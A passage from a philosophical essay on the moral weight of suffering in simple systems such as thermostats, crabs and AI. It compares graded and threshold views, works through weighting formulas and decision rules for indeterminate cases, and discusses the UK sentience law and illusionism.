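But a hierarchy of status ranks only beings that already have moral standing. On Kagan's view, a being has standing if it is sentient or has agency, which means having preferences about how its life goes. Ladak notes that Kagan considers even minimal agency enough. Kagan imagines a civilization of robots that are not conscious but have goals and make plans, and a scientist who captures one to dissect it while its mother begs for its life. He thinks dissecting it would be horrendous. Ladak points out that the pleading mother makes it hard to tell how much of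 this reaction is due to the robots' agency. Ranking beings by status also doesn't settle whether a thermostat, which makes no plans, has a minimal preference because it tends to restore a temperature.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that "significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity". They call this the cognitive capacity requirement. It leaves open whether a thermostat is conscious to an insignificant degree. They note that many theories, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to at least some degree, but add that those theories or readings of them could be wrong.

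The requirement plausibly explains why a thermostat could not have anything like a human life, but it is less clear what it implies about a single pain. Bostrom and Shulman separate the quantity of experience from its quality. In their view, running the same program twice produces twice as much experience without changing what the experience is like. Quality varies in several ways, including how much a mind is aware of and how strong its pains are. A fully alert human is aware of far more than a drowsy mouse, but a mouse with a broken leg might have a stronger pain than a human with a headache. So even if broad awareness requires a great deal of computation, strong pain might require less. The word "significant" also leaves the amount unspecified, and anyone who tried to specify it would have to choose among the measures of complexity that gave different results for the padded thermostat.

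### Would some people count for less?

Graded views that exclude no one may still rank human beings. If a person's pain counts for more than a pig's because the person has more developed capacities, then a person with an excellent memory would seem to count for more than one with a poor memory. Ouyang finds this a compelling reason to reject Kagan's hierarchy, because most people think that all adults without cognitive impairments have the same moral status. Arneson asks why, if the gap between beings just below and just above the line for personhood matters morally, an equally large gap between saints and brutes would not matter as much.

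Kagan has two replies. The first is that differences in moral status among ordinary adults are small enough to ignore in practice. But he admits that most people would reject any such difference, even if it were ignored in practice. The second is that moral rules should suit people's limited knowledge and motivation, so the rules we live by need not reflect every difference. Ouyang thinks neither reply works.

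Arneson considers a similar practical defence of equality, that people are bad at measuring one another's capacities and too prejudiced to be trusted to rank them. He doubts that equality rests on this alone. He says he is undoubtedly less intelligent than many people but still thinks his right to live as he chooses should count as much as theirs.

Rankings can also extend above humans. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that some digital minds could have stronger moral claims than any human, either because their interests are stronger or because they are "super-patients", minds with a higher moral status. If greater capacities give a human higher status than a mouse, a defender of the hierarchy needs to explain why even greater capacities wouldn't raise status further.

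The objection from equality is much weaker against a view on which only the intensity of suffering varies. A nurse who attends first to the patient in greater pain does not imply that the other patient is worth less. The objection is stronger against the claim that two people's equally intense pains count differently because one of them is more fully a sufferer. A graded view of suffering can avoid this claim by treating differences between healthy adults as differences in what they feel, but it then needs a reason to treat differences between a person and a simple controller differently.

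### Three ways to weigh a bad state

Suppose researchers had an index x of how much of the mechanism for suffering a system has. A brick scores 0, a thermostat scores 1, and ordinary adults score between 90 and 100. Let w be the weight that a bad state of a given intensity has in a system with score x. Here are three simple ways to calculate it:

- straight line: w = x/100
- S-curve: w = 1/(1 + e^(−(x−50)/5))
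- late start: w = max(0, (x−30)/70)

The S-curve stays near zero at low scores, rises fastest at 50 and levels off near one. At a score of 1, the weight is about 1/e^9.8, or roughly 1/18,000. The late-start curve is zero up to a score of 30 and then rises in a straight line.

| Score x | Straight line | S-curve | Late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (brick) | 0 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 1 (thermostat) | 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0 |
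| 30 | 0.30 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.9997 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99995 | 1 |

None of these formulas has a jump. The largest change in weight for a one-point change in score is about 0.05, in the middle of the S-curve. Mistakes about where suffering begins also matter much less. If the late start should have been at 32 instead of 30, a system with a score of 31 gets a weight of 0.014 instead of zero. With an all-or-nothing cutoff, the same mistake would give it a weight of one.

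However, the straight line gives the thermostat a hundredth of the maximum weight. Small weights can add up, so a hundred cold thermostats would count as much as one person scoring 100 in an equally intense bad state. The S-curve reduces the thermostat's weight to about 0.00006, but it never reaches zero, and even the brick gets about 0.00005. Subtracting the brick's weight leaves the thermostat with 0.00001. Replacing 5 with 0.5 in the formula would make the curve steeper and reduce the thermostat's weight to less than 10^−42, but the weight would then jump from 0.12 at a score of 49 to 0.88 at 51, so the curve would almost be a cutoff.

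Whether these small weights are acceptable depends on why a suffering thermostat seemed absurd. If the absurdity was that we might have to make sacrifices for thermostats, a small enough weight may remove it. But if it is absurd that a thermostat suffers at all, a weight of 0.00001 doesn't help, because the thermostat still suffers. Tomasik can accept such a weight because he never thought that thermostats clearly don't suffer.

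The late start is the most useful of the three for a defender of a threshold, because it gives the thermostat exactly zero and still has no jump. But it has a cutoff at 30, and the critic can ask why it isn't at 20. If the line started at 20 and still reached one at 100, a system with a score of 29 would get a weight of 0.11 instead of zero, and the weight at 40 would rise from 0.14 to 0.25.

The straight line's results depend on how researchers scale the index, even though it seems the most neutral of the three because it avoids picking a starting point. If they squared every score and divided the result by 100, the systems would stay in the same order and the index would still run from 0 to 100. But the thermostat's weight would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the weight of a system that had scored 50 would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. To justify the straight line, researchers would need a reason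 to think that equal steps on their index are equal steps in moral importance.

The formulas also treat people differently. With the straight line, a headache in an adult scoring 90 counts for 10% less than an equally intense one in an adult scoring 100. With the S-curve, the difference is about 0.03%, which resembles Kagan's suggestion that differences among adults are too small to matter in practice. Neither makes people exactly equal. A formula could do so by rising from zero at 30 to one at 80 and staying there:

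w = min(1, max(0, (x−30)/50))

This version gives the thermostat a weight of zero and every ordinary adult a weight of one, and each point between 30 and 80 adds only 0.02. It is close to Arneson's thick line, except that systems in the middle have partial weight instead of indeterminate status. Both of his objections still apply, so a defender would have to explain what a system gains at 30 that makes its bad states matter, and why having more of it makes no further difference after 80.

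## How should we act when there is no fact about whether a system suffers?

Even if a borderline machine's status is indeterminate, like that of the beings inside Arneson's thick line, an engineer who can end its bad state still has to decide whether to do so.

Not knowing whether a system suffers is different from there being no fact about whether it does. The philosopher Robert Williams (2017) illustrates this kind of difference in *Indeterminate Oughts* with a voter who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary and now prefers Fred's policies. In one version, she can't remember what she said. In the other, she remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous, and she was neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. A friend with a better memory could help her in the first version. In the second, she already knows everything the friend could tell her, and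 it doesn't settle whether she promised.

### Forty per cent sure or forty per cent true

Suppose the engineer has two machines. One is in a sealed case. She is 40% confident that it is c1000, whose states do everything an injured dog's states do, and 60% confident that it is c0, the plain thermostat. The other is c459, and she knows exactly how it works. If the 401 sharpenings of "suffers" each put the first sufferer at a different machine from c300 to c700, c459 suffers on 160 of them, or about 40%. Each machine is in a state that amounts to 100 units of pain if the machine suffers. She can end either state only by giving a colleague a headache of 10 units.

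For the sealed machine, the usual method is to multiply the possible benefit by its probability. This gives an expected benefit of 40, which outweighs the 10 units of harm from her colleague's headache, so ending the state without looking has an expected gain of 30. Opening the case first raises the expected gain to 36, because she has a 40% chance of gaining 90 and otherwise spares her colleague a pointless headache. Looking is therefore worth up to 6 units of trouble. Further study of c459 has no such value, because there is nothing left for her to find out.

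The cases also differ when many systems are involved. Among a thousand sealed machines, each with an independent 40% chance of being c1000, about 400 would suffer, and she could be almost certain of preventing a good deal of pain. A thousand copies of c459 all suffer on 160 of the sharpenings and none suffers on the other 241, so there is no sharpening on which 400 of them suffer.

Whether the two 40% figures should carry the same weight depends on what vagueness is. Epistemicists think c459 either suffers or doesn't, but nobody can find out which. An epistemicist who considered all 401 positions equally likely would be 40% confident that it suffers, and could treat it like a sealed case that nobody can open. But Williams thinks that only uncertainty about facts, not uncertainty about values, should affect what a person ought to do. He leans towards counting vagueness as a source of uncertainty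 about facts, though he knows of no compelling argument either way.

Other theories give different results. Williams illustrates this by asking whether a bower bird that values only blue things should value an object that is borderline blue. Normally, counting the blue things gives the same total as counting the things of which "this is blue" is true. But if "this is blue" is neither true nor false of a borderline object, the second method leaves the object out, while the first gives no definite total. A few philosophers think that borderline statements are both true and false, and on their view the second method includes the object. On a degree theory, the bird could count it as 0.4 of a blue thing.

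The same choices arise for c459:

| How the borderline case enters the decision | Result for c459 |
|---|---|
| There is an unknown fact, and her confidence is 40% | Expected benefit 40, so end the state |
| "c459 suffers" is not true, and only true cases count | Benefit 0, so leave it |
| "c459 suffers" is both true and false, and all true cases count | Benefit 100, so end it |
| It is 0.4 true, and the pain counts in proportion | Benefit 40, so end it |
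| It is 0.4 true, and she picks the act that is permissible to the highest degree | Leaving it scores 0.6 and ending it 0.4, so leave it |

Williams thinks the method in the last row is the best of those that give up ordinary true-or-false logic. It ranks clearly permissible acts first, then borderline ones, then clearly wrong ones. But the ranking doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If c459's state amounted to a million units of pain, leaving it would still score 0.6. Williams acknowledges that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty fails. A doctor shouldn't prescribe the drug most likely to be best if it might kill the patient and a safer drug would work nearly as well.

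Weighting the pain by 0.4 avoids this problem, and it is a reasonable policy for someone who already accepts a degree theory. But the number is much less secure than the engineer's confidence about the sealed machine, which she could test by opening many such machines and counting how often she found c1000. The figure for c459 comes from giving 401 sharpenings equal weight, and no observation could show that some of them deserve more.

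### Making up one's mind

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops an approach with no averaging at all. His example is a machine called the Cabinet. Alpha enters it, someone called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about his own future. He can spend his money on a last party or invest it so that Omega becomes rich. Williams assigns these values:

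| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Have the party | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and the party −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, he has no probabilities to assign to the outcomes. On one sharpening he should invest, and on the other he should have the party. Under a rule called Caprice, he may do anything that is best on at least one sharpening. Under a stricter rule, Randomize, he must choose at random, with chances that match the share of sharpenings in favour of each act. Williams wants to show what could make it rational for someone to invest on one occasion and refuse on another, but he does not claim to have proved that this is the right response.

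Under Randomize, the engineer would end c459's bad state 40% of the time. It is hard to see why a machine should get relief on Monday but not on Tuesday when nothing about it has changed. Inconsistent choices can also do harm. Suppose a restaurant treats crabs as able to suffer and pays £1,000 for equipment to stun them. The next morning, before using the equipment, the restaurant decides that crabs don't suffer and pays £200 to have it taken away. It has spent £1,200 without helping any crabs, which is worse than doing nothing, whether or not crabs suffer.

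To prevent this, Williams proposes that people faced with an indeterminate question should choose an answer and treat it as binding in later cases. In his 2017 paper, he holds that an act is permissible for someone in this position unless it is determinately wrong, because a critic who takes no side on the borderline question has no grounds for blaming that person. Only someone who had made the opposite judgement could blame them, and that judgement would be just as groundless as theirs.

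Williams admits that this should leave people uneasy, especially when a lot is at stake. Once the engineer decides that c459 suffers, she thinks it would be wrong to ignore its state, yet she could just as easily have decided the other way. He treats this unreliability as a fault in the person, even when the act is right, and thinks a good person avoids such decisions when she can. If either c0 or c459 could do an unpleasant job, the engineer should use c0.

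### Birch's four options

The stakes are high when the unsettled cases include most of the animal kingdom. Birch begins with the "higher priority principle". Under this principle, if a being consciously experiences the promotion or frustration of its interests, those interests deserve higher moral priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. The principle leaves open whether the unconscious being's interests count for less or for nothing. It also leaves open whether the conscious being's interests always take precedence or only get extra weight, in which case the interests of enough unconscious beings could outweigh them.

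Birch formulates the principle this way because neither consciousness nor value seems sufficient by itself. Some experiments suggest that people try harder for a larger sum of money even when its image appears too briefly to see consciously. A system could therefore represent things as good or bad without feeling anything, and Birch doubts that this would be enough for higher priority. An animal whose only experience was a kind of white noise would have no experience of things going well or badly for it. Unlike that animal, a being like Mr Spock, with conscious thoughts and projects but no pleasant or unpleasant feelings, would consciously register the failure of its projects. An illusionist would have to restate the principle in functional terms.

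If it is indeterminate whether octopuses, birds and insects are conscious, then under the principle, it is also indeterminate whether their interests deserve higher priority. Birch considers four ways to make decisions despite this indeterminacy.

His most permissive rule, adapted from Williams's idea, lets people treat such an animal as either conscious or not, as long as they are consistent. This might be tolerable if borderline cases were rare. But when they include almost everything except mammals, one arbitrary decision would determine how a person should treat all of them, including any future robots. Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves human-level ethical thought and has a concept of consciousness as unsettled as ours. The rule would allow these birds to decide that consciousness requires a bird's neurons, and then to give human beings no more priority than unconscious things.

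The cautious alternative is to treat every animal whose consciousness is indeterminate as fully conscious whenever people might cause it to suffer. This rule is hard to accept when interests conflict. Suppose someone can save only one of two beings from torture, and it is determinate that one is conscious but indeterminate whether the other is. The rule treats the two alike, although a definite obligation seems more pressing than an indefinite one.

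Birch's remaining two rules keep the caution but favour determinately conscious animals. One gives their interests absolute priority, so preventing a mouse's mild discomfort would come before preventing agony in any number of octopuses. The other gives their interests extra weight, perhaps by counting a mouse's pain ten times as much as a similar state in an octopus. Birch thinks either rule might be adequate for a small number of borderline animals. But if mammals are the determinate cases only because they share our kind of neurons, both rules favour animals for resembling us, and the birds could use either rule against us. The second rule also needs a weight that isn't arbitrary.

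A defender of a functional account doesn't have to worry about neurons and can use the last rule for c459, with the share of sharpenings as the weight. But that share would change if the borderline region ran from c350 to c650, and nobody knows exactly where the region's edges are. The defender would also have to choose among the functional roles that begin at c50, c440 and c900. A mind with a further function that people lack could adopt a definition that excluded humans, as Birch's birds could.

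Birch doesn't regard these difficulties as evidence against materialism, because the fact that a view has bleak consequences doesn't make it false.

### Is the vagueness in the word or in the world?

All these rules are for deciding what to do when a question has no answer, and they don't explain why it has none. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty describes a zygote growing into a child in an artificial incubator. At some stage, people would give it a higher moral status than a cat. He asks whether it gains that status in a specific millisecond.

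Imprecise language seems to explain vagueness about colours. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, remarks that nobody worries about whether an apple called Kidd's Orange Red is really red, but people do worry about whether an act is permissible. She argues that if moral facts are part of the basic structure of the world and independent of how we think about them, moral vagueness must be in the world too, and would remain even if people knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

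In one of Schoenfield's examples, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and there seems to be no exact second at which looking away becomes wrong. Suppose "permissible" is vague because speakers have never settled exactly what it applies to, and small changes in usage would change its boundaries. Darryl could then learn from a survey of how people use the word that looking away for 30 seconds was clearly permissible. Schoenfield finds this absurd, because linguistic data can't resolve a moral problem. If small changes in usage instead make no difference, because some moral property is the best candidate for the word to refer to, then the word should refer to exactly that property and its meaning would not be vague.

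Critics can reply that a survey would not settle a borderline case, since the case is borderline because usage leaves it open. This reply seems correct, but some oddness remains, because the survey could still show Darryl that his case was clear after all, which is a moral discovery of a sort. Wen claims to have an account that places moral vagueness in language and is compatible with a minimal form of moral realism.

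Williams raises a similar problem for epistemicists. Two communities that used "permissible" somewhat differently would still seem to disagree about what is permissible, so the word's reference does not appear to shift with usage. But Williamson's explanation of why nobody can find the boundary requires the reference to shift. Hawthorne's *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) defends epistemicism against several recent objections. Hawthorne also thinks sorites arguments can teach us something about ethics.

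Schoenfield does not positively defend vagueness in the world, and she notes that people who reject it can instead treat her argument as a reason to doubt moral realism. Her conclusion is also about "permissible", and "suffers" might be vague for a different reason. Still, her example is a good test. It would be absurd to settle how much a lobster's state matters by asking English speakers how they use the word "suffer".

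### When is a stipulated line justified?

Bernard Williams pointed out, about embryo research, that people can have good reasons to draw a line even if another position would have done as well. Restaurants, inspectors and courts need to give the same answer about the same animal, and a law in effect decides for the whole society. If each decided separately, the result would be the kind of waste that the crab restaurant caused.

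But this justifies only a choice among admissible positions, which rules out a line that excludes dogs. Within the borderline region, a legislature can consider which error would be worse and how burdensome protection would be. If stunning a crab takes a few seconds and boiling it alive might be terrible for it, that is a good reason to include crabs. The legislature should also be able to move the line when new evidence shows that a case it considered borderline was only poorly understood.

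British law on octopuses and crabs provides a real example. In 2021 the government had introduced a bill on animal sentience that covered only vertebrates. It had also asked a team at the London School of Economics, led by Jonathan Birch, to review the evidence on cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and prawns. The team examined more than 300 scientific studies using eight criteria:

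- The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
- It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
- Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
- Painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to harmful stimuli.
- It trades off avoiding harm against getting something it wants.
- It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
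- It learns to associate harmful stimuli with other things, in ways that go beyond simply getting used to them or becoming more sensitive.
- It values a painkiller or anaesthetic when it is injured.

Crook's study of injured pygmy octopuses is relevant to several possible signs of suffering. To study trade-offs, researchers gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more willing to leave a kind of shell they liked less.

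The team rated its confidence that each group of animals met each criterion. High or very high confidence on at least seven criteria counted as very strong evidence of sentience, on five or six as strong evidence, and on three or four as substantial evidence. Octopuses met seven and true crabs five. The evidence was weaker for several other groups, including many prawns, partly because few people had studied them. The team stressed that a lack of evidence was not a sign that an animal was unlikely to be sentient, and recommended that the law protect all cephalopods and decapods.

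The government extended its bill accordingly, and the bill became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The responsible minister must then respond to Parliament. The Act does not ban boiling lobsters alive or impose any duty on restaurants.

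Whether an anaesthetic stops an octopus from grooming a wound and whether a crab has the relevant nerve pathways are questions of evidence. Evidence about pain in other animals also informed the choice of these eight criteria, but somebody had to decide how many to use and whether to count them equally. Drawing the line between "substantial" and "strong" evidence between four and five criteria is a convention, and so is the use of whole biological orders. Krill look much like small prawns but aren't decapods, so they fall outside the Act, as do insects. Ministers can respond to later evidence by adding other invertebrates through regulation.

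These conventions don't make the Act arbitrary in the way critics of thresholds allege. The review graded the evidence that animals are sentient, and did not claim that sentience begins when an animal meets a fifth criterion. A crab with strong evidence that it meets five criteria need not feel more than a prawn that nobody has studied. The law could therefore use a clear boundary without first answering the placement question. The Act also created only a light duty, and limited evidence can justify considering prawns more easily than it could justify a ban on catching them.

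### Lines for artificial systems

The same tests are much less useful for chatbots. A language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing about pain, so its descriptions of pain are poor evidence that it feels any. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Birch warns that millions of people may wrongly attribute human-like consciousness to AI companions that imitate human behaviour. He also thinks AI might develop forms of consciousness very unlike ours. He wants people to take both possibilities seriously, and notes that measures against one danger can make the other worse. Birch doesn't draw a line between conscious and unconscious programs.

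Other proposals base duties on evidence instead of on suffering itself. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and is good enough to guide precautions. He would let panels of ordinary citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic treats their moral status as deeply uncertain. By contrast, a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare all AI systems non-sentient by law. This rule would be clear, but it would rest entirely on a decision, and no discovery about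 a particular system could change how that system is classified.

These proposals deal mainly with uncertainty, but if a system like c459 existed, more research might show only that it was a borderline case. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza have suggested avoiding the problem by not building systems whose moral status is unclear. This policy matches Robert Williams's view that a good person avoids groundless judgements when she can. But companies could follow this policy only if they knew roughly where the unclear cases begin, and there is no agreement even about that for language models.

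## Does a threshold merely rename the trivialization problem?

A legislature can protect crabs by using a rough cutoff and a list of signs of suffering, but a threshold view of suffering must explain why a thermostat in a cold room doesn't suffer even though its state functions like pain on a tiny scale. Critics complain that answering "it isn't complex enough" only renames the problem.

According to the critics, "complex enough to suffer" is a circular explanation, like one in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*. In the play, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to put people to sleep.

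### Circularity, regress and grounding

The complaint combines three arguments, and a threshold could survive one of them and still fail another.

The circularity argument concerns how people decide what "complex enough" means. Suppose someone says that thermostats don't suffer because they fall below the minimum complexity. Asked where the minimum lies, she puts it somewhere above thermostats and below dogs, because thermostats clearly don't suffer and dogs clearly do. She has used her verdicts to place the minimum, so she can't also use the minimum to explain them. It doesn't help her with new cases either, because she would have to decide whether crabs suffer before she could tell whether a crab is complex enough.

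She could avoid this by naming a capacity, such as monitoring one's own states, but she faces a regress. A programmer can add a few lines to the learning thermostat so that it records how often its sensor has failed and relies on the sensor less. If this counts as self-monitoring, the thermostat still qualifies. If she answers that the self-monitoring has to be rich enough, she has brought back the phrase she was trying to replace. The same can happen with memory, attention or planning, as the small networks showed for theories of consciousness. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy describes a short Python program that illustrates an illusionist account of consciousness. Shevlin's *Trivial Realisation Argument* (2015) allows theorists to reserve judgement about a system whose workings nobody understands, but they can't do the same for a program when they can read every line of it.

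Even a precise threshold with no trivial instances would leave open why crossing it matters morally. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer supposes that scientists have found a single natural kind, F, that matches our reports of experience perfectly and is definitely present or absent in every creature. He thinks we would still have to ask why F should bring any special value.

### Complexity as a ground and as a sign

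*Complexity is a cop-out* distinguishes two things people might mean when they say a thermostat is too simple to matter. They might mean that complexity itself makes something a moral patient (the *de dicto* reading). The author doubts that anyone seriously believes this, since a Rube Goldberg machine would then deserve more concern than a plain switch that does the same job. Or they might mean that there is some property P that every moral patient must have, and that everything with P is complex (the *de re* reading).

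The author thinks it is probably true that everything with P is complex. This claim supports a valid argument that the thermostat lacks P, since the thermostat isn't complex. Similarly, we can tell that a matchbox doesn't contain a car engine because the matchbox is too small, although size isn't what makes something an engine.

This reasoning can only rule suffering out. It could show that a thermostat is too simple to suffer, but it could never show that a machine does suffer, because a complex machine may still lack P. It also requires some knowledge of P. We know that a matchbox is too small for an engine only because we know something about engines, and someone with no idea what P is can't know that P requires complexity, let alone how much. So on this reading the thermostat doesn't matter because it lacks P, and the defender of the threshold still has to say what P is.

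Helmut's mistake was to choose a property just because everyone he thought mattered had it. The same method would give us plenty of candidates for P. Having a backbone, for instance, separates the clear cases, since people and dogs have one and thermostats don't, but nobody thinks it is why a dog's broken leg matters. The author suspects that people are less wary of "complexity" than of eye colour because it sounds scientific and a little mysterious.

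The author adds that no philosopher they have encountered bases moral status on complexity. The author demands an explanation of why any natural property should be necessary for moral status. Requiring a survival instinct, a capacity for language or an evolutionary history would exclude the thermostat, but the author can't see an objective reason to care about any of them.

### What a defender can say

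Molière's joke is slightly unfair to the candidate who says opium causes sleep because it has a power to cause sleep. His answer at least attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to something else about the treatment, so a chemist who wants to know more should study the opium. The pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner did so in the early nineteenth century and isolated morphine. "Complex enough" could likewise stand for a property that researchers have yet to specify, and it would at least give them a reason to study how a system is organized.

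Leonard Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* compares the word "consciousness" with the word "water". People first identified water as a clear, odourless liquid that freezes at 0°C, and the word turned out to refer to H₂O, including samples that don't fit that description. Dung suggests that people's ideas about consciousness might help pick out its nature in the same way. One such idea is that a brain as complex and interconnected as a human one is normally enough for consciousness. Complexity could then help us find the property that matters without being that property.

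It is also sometimes reasonable to rely on verdicts about particular cases. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson imagines defending a new thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. People would be right to throw it away, because they use "heat" to mean whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Checking a thermometer against such cases is a way of calibrating it. By the same reasoning, we should reject a theory of suffering that ranks a thermostat above a dog.

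But a calibrated thermometer can measure the temperature of tea or bathwater without anyone deciding the answer beforehand, whereas the standard "complex enough" doesn't settle whether a crab can suffer. Calibration also doesn't show that the simplest systems don't suffer at all, which the defender needs to establish. Ice is colder than boiling water but still contains a good deal of heat. Similarly, Tomasik could agree that a dog suffers far more than a thermostat and still think that the thermostat suffers a little.

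The circularity argument therefore works against a defender who has nothing to add to "complex enough", but not against one who uses the phrase to guide a search.

A defender of a threshold can answer the regress argument by requiring several capacities together. A few dozen neurons were enough to supply several theories' features side by side, but the defender could also require each capacity to affect the others. For example, the memory of an injury would have to change the system's plans, and those plans would have to direct its attention. Eight capacities form 28 pairs, so an engineer would have to build far more than eight small parts.

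The regress argument depends on our confidence that the smallest system meeting a criterion doesn't suffer, and we become less confident as that system becomes more like an animal. If the smallest system with all eight capacities working together were as complex as a bee, many people would be unsure whether it suffered. This is a strong reply, but a defender who chose the eight capacities only because dogs have them would be repeating Helmut's mistake, so she still has to explain what the capacities do together that makes a bad state bad.

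She can also argue that trivial instances are harmless. With a standard software library, a program that plays legal chess moves needs only two lines, one to list the legal moves and one to pick a move at random. When one of 30 legal moves is checkmate, it misses the win 29 times out of 30. Nobody concludes that "plays chess" is an empty phrase, or that playing chess must involve something beyond choosing moves. Someone might object that the program isn't really playing because it doesn't try to win. A third line could make it capture a piece whenever possible, and people could then argue about whether that counts as trying, but chess players don't need to settle any of this. Perhaps a thermostat suffers only in the sense in which the two-line program plays chess, and it is a mistake to think that anything important follows.

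This reply shows that a functional account isn't false just because some very simple device satisfies it. But we know the two-line program falls short because it has no ability to win. For suffering, a defender would have to say what the thermostat's state has too little of, and why more of it would make the state worse.

Another reply is that concern for others may rest on our considered attitudes, the ones we would have after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. Every explanation of why something matters has to stop somewhere. People who believe in phenomenal properties stop at the awful feel of pain, and can only say it is obvious that awful feelings matter. We could stop instead at what people care about on reflection. Heating engineers know exactly how thermostats work and don't pity them, while vets who know how a dog's pain works still want to relieve it. On this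 view, the engineers aren't missing a fact that would show thermostats matter. *Complexity is a cop-out* calls for reasons for concern that hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, but a defender of this reply can answer that there are no such reasons, even for human pain.

The drawback is that Helmut has attitudes too. If he knew all the facts, thought carefully about them and still didn't care about people with brown eyes, we could disagree with him but couldn't show that he was mistaken. A defender might answer that few people would remain like Helmut once they saw that the same things hurt brown-eyed and blue-eyed people. But then she is assuming that our attitudes respond to people being hurt, so she still needs to say what being hurt consists of and whether a thermostat can be hurt.

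### Are illusionists worse placed?

Believers in phenomenal properties can simply answer that being hurt feels awful, and they can tell anyone who doubts that this matters to pay attention to their next toothache. *Complexity is a cop-out* raises the worry that illusionists can't do the same, because they think the awful inner quality that people seem to find there doesn't exist.

Kammerer thinks people treat phenomenal consciousness as a "black box", in that they are sure it determines who matters morally but disagree about what it is. He compares them to believers who agree that everyone must obey God's will but disagree about what God wants. People are so sure that consciousness matters because the badness of pain seems obvious to anyone who attends to it. But Kammerer argues that if the mind is entirely material, attending to our experiences misleads us, since they seem to be non-physical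 and immediately known when they are neither. We would then have much less reason to trust our impression that they have a special kind of value. He concludes only that we have lost our main reason for being so certain that pain's feel makes it bad, not that pain isn't bad. His argument also applies to physicalists who think phenomenal consciousness is real but quite unlike what it seems to be.

Dung replies that introspection can be wrong about some things and right about others. Someone who wrongly thinks her pain is non-physical can still be right that she is in pain. Dung thinks the judgement that pain is bad is similarly reliable, because it doesn't depend on any view about what pain is made of. Following the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, he expresses this judgement as "Whatever this is, this is really bad", which could be true of a process in the brain.

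Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, gives three reasons to remain doubtful. First, extreme confidence is easy to undermine. Finding one mistake in the Bible should shake someone who thought every word was infallible, but not someone who expected a few errors. Second, the badness of pain seemed certain partly because pain seemed to be immediately known, and introspection misleads us about this. In the same way, if a letter vouching for a witness turns out to be mistaken, we should trust the witness less, even if we haven't caught him in a lie. Third, people usually believe that conscious pain is much worse than the most similar unconscious state. Like the mistaken belief that conscious states are non-physical, this belief sets them apart from everything else. Kammerer admits that these points probably won't settle the dispute.

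He also distinguishes having value from having a distinctive kind of value. Men have rights, but none that women lack, because their rights come from being human. In the same way, conscious states might be valuable because of a property that some unconscious states share. He suggests being a "suitably complex mental state" as a possible example. He says the details of the example aren't important, and for his argument they aren't, but anyone who used the phrase to defend a threshold would have to say what "suitably" means.

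Dung's reply seems enough to support the belief that a toothache is bad. It is less useful for thermostats, because we have to know what "this" refers to before we can ask whether another system has it. *Does illusionism kill sentientism?*, which has the same author as *Complexity is a cop-out*, raises the same difficulty Birch found with octopuses. Someone who points inward at a pain can say only that it feels bad, which doesn't tell us whether she means a functional state or a physical one, or whether a robot with the same organization but different materials could be in pain.

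One might answer that if silicon chips took over the jobs of her neurons, she would still judge that she was in pain, so she must have been pointing at a functional state. The author objects that we could also replace her whole brain with a typewriter that prints "I am in pain, and it's awful!" We could say that the typewriter lacks the right organization, but that assumes organization is what matters, which is the point in dispute. The author concludes that we must give up one of three things: the view that moral status depends on the capacity for good and bad experiences, the idea that we can define pain by pointing at it, or illusionism.

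Illusionists can give up the idea about pointing without losing much. They can agree with everyone else on examples of pain, then ask what makes these examples bad. Frankish does this, and answers that they are bad because of the reactions pain produces, such as seized attention and a desire for relief. He thinks that when people who can reflect on themselves have these reactions, they reliably come to believe that they are in a bad state. That reliability justifies the belief, so they don't need direct access to an inner quality.

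Frankish supports this answer by changing Kammerer's example of Piotr, who wakes every night to an hour of terrible pain. To know how bad the phenomenal feel is by itself, we have to take away all the reactions. Piotr is now relaxed and can think calmly about pleasant things. He doesn't want relief and doesn't even believe he is in pain, but he is in agony. Frankish can't imagine this, and he has no intuition that it would be worse than having all the reactions without the feel.

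Pain asymbolia, which Dung mentions in passing, seems to fit Frankish's view. People with this condition, which can follow brain damage, say they feel pain but don't mind it. A believer in phenomenal properties could reply that these people have lost the awful part of the feeling, and that nobody could have the awful part without wanting it to stop. But anyone who says this is describing the awfulness partly by its effect on a person, and so moves some way towards Frankish's view.

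His account also distinguishes the typewriter from the chips without simply assuming that organization matters. The typewriter prints a sentence about pain, but it has no attention that pain could capture or train of thought that pain could interrupt. Chips that performed all the neurons' functions would preserve both.

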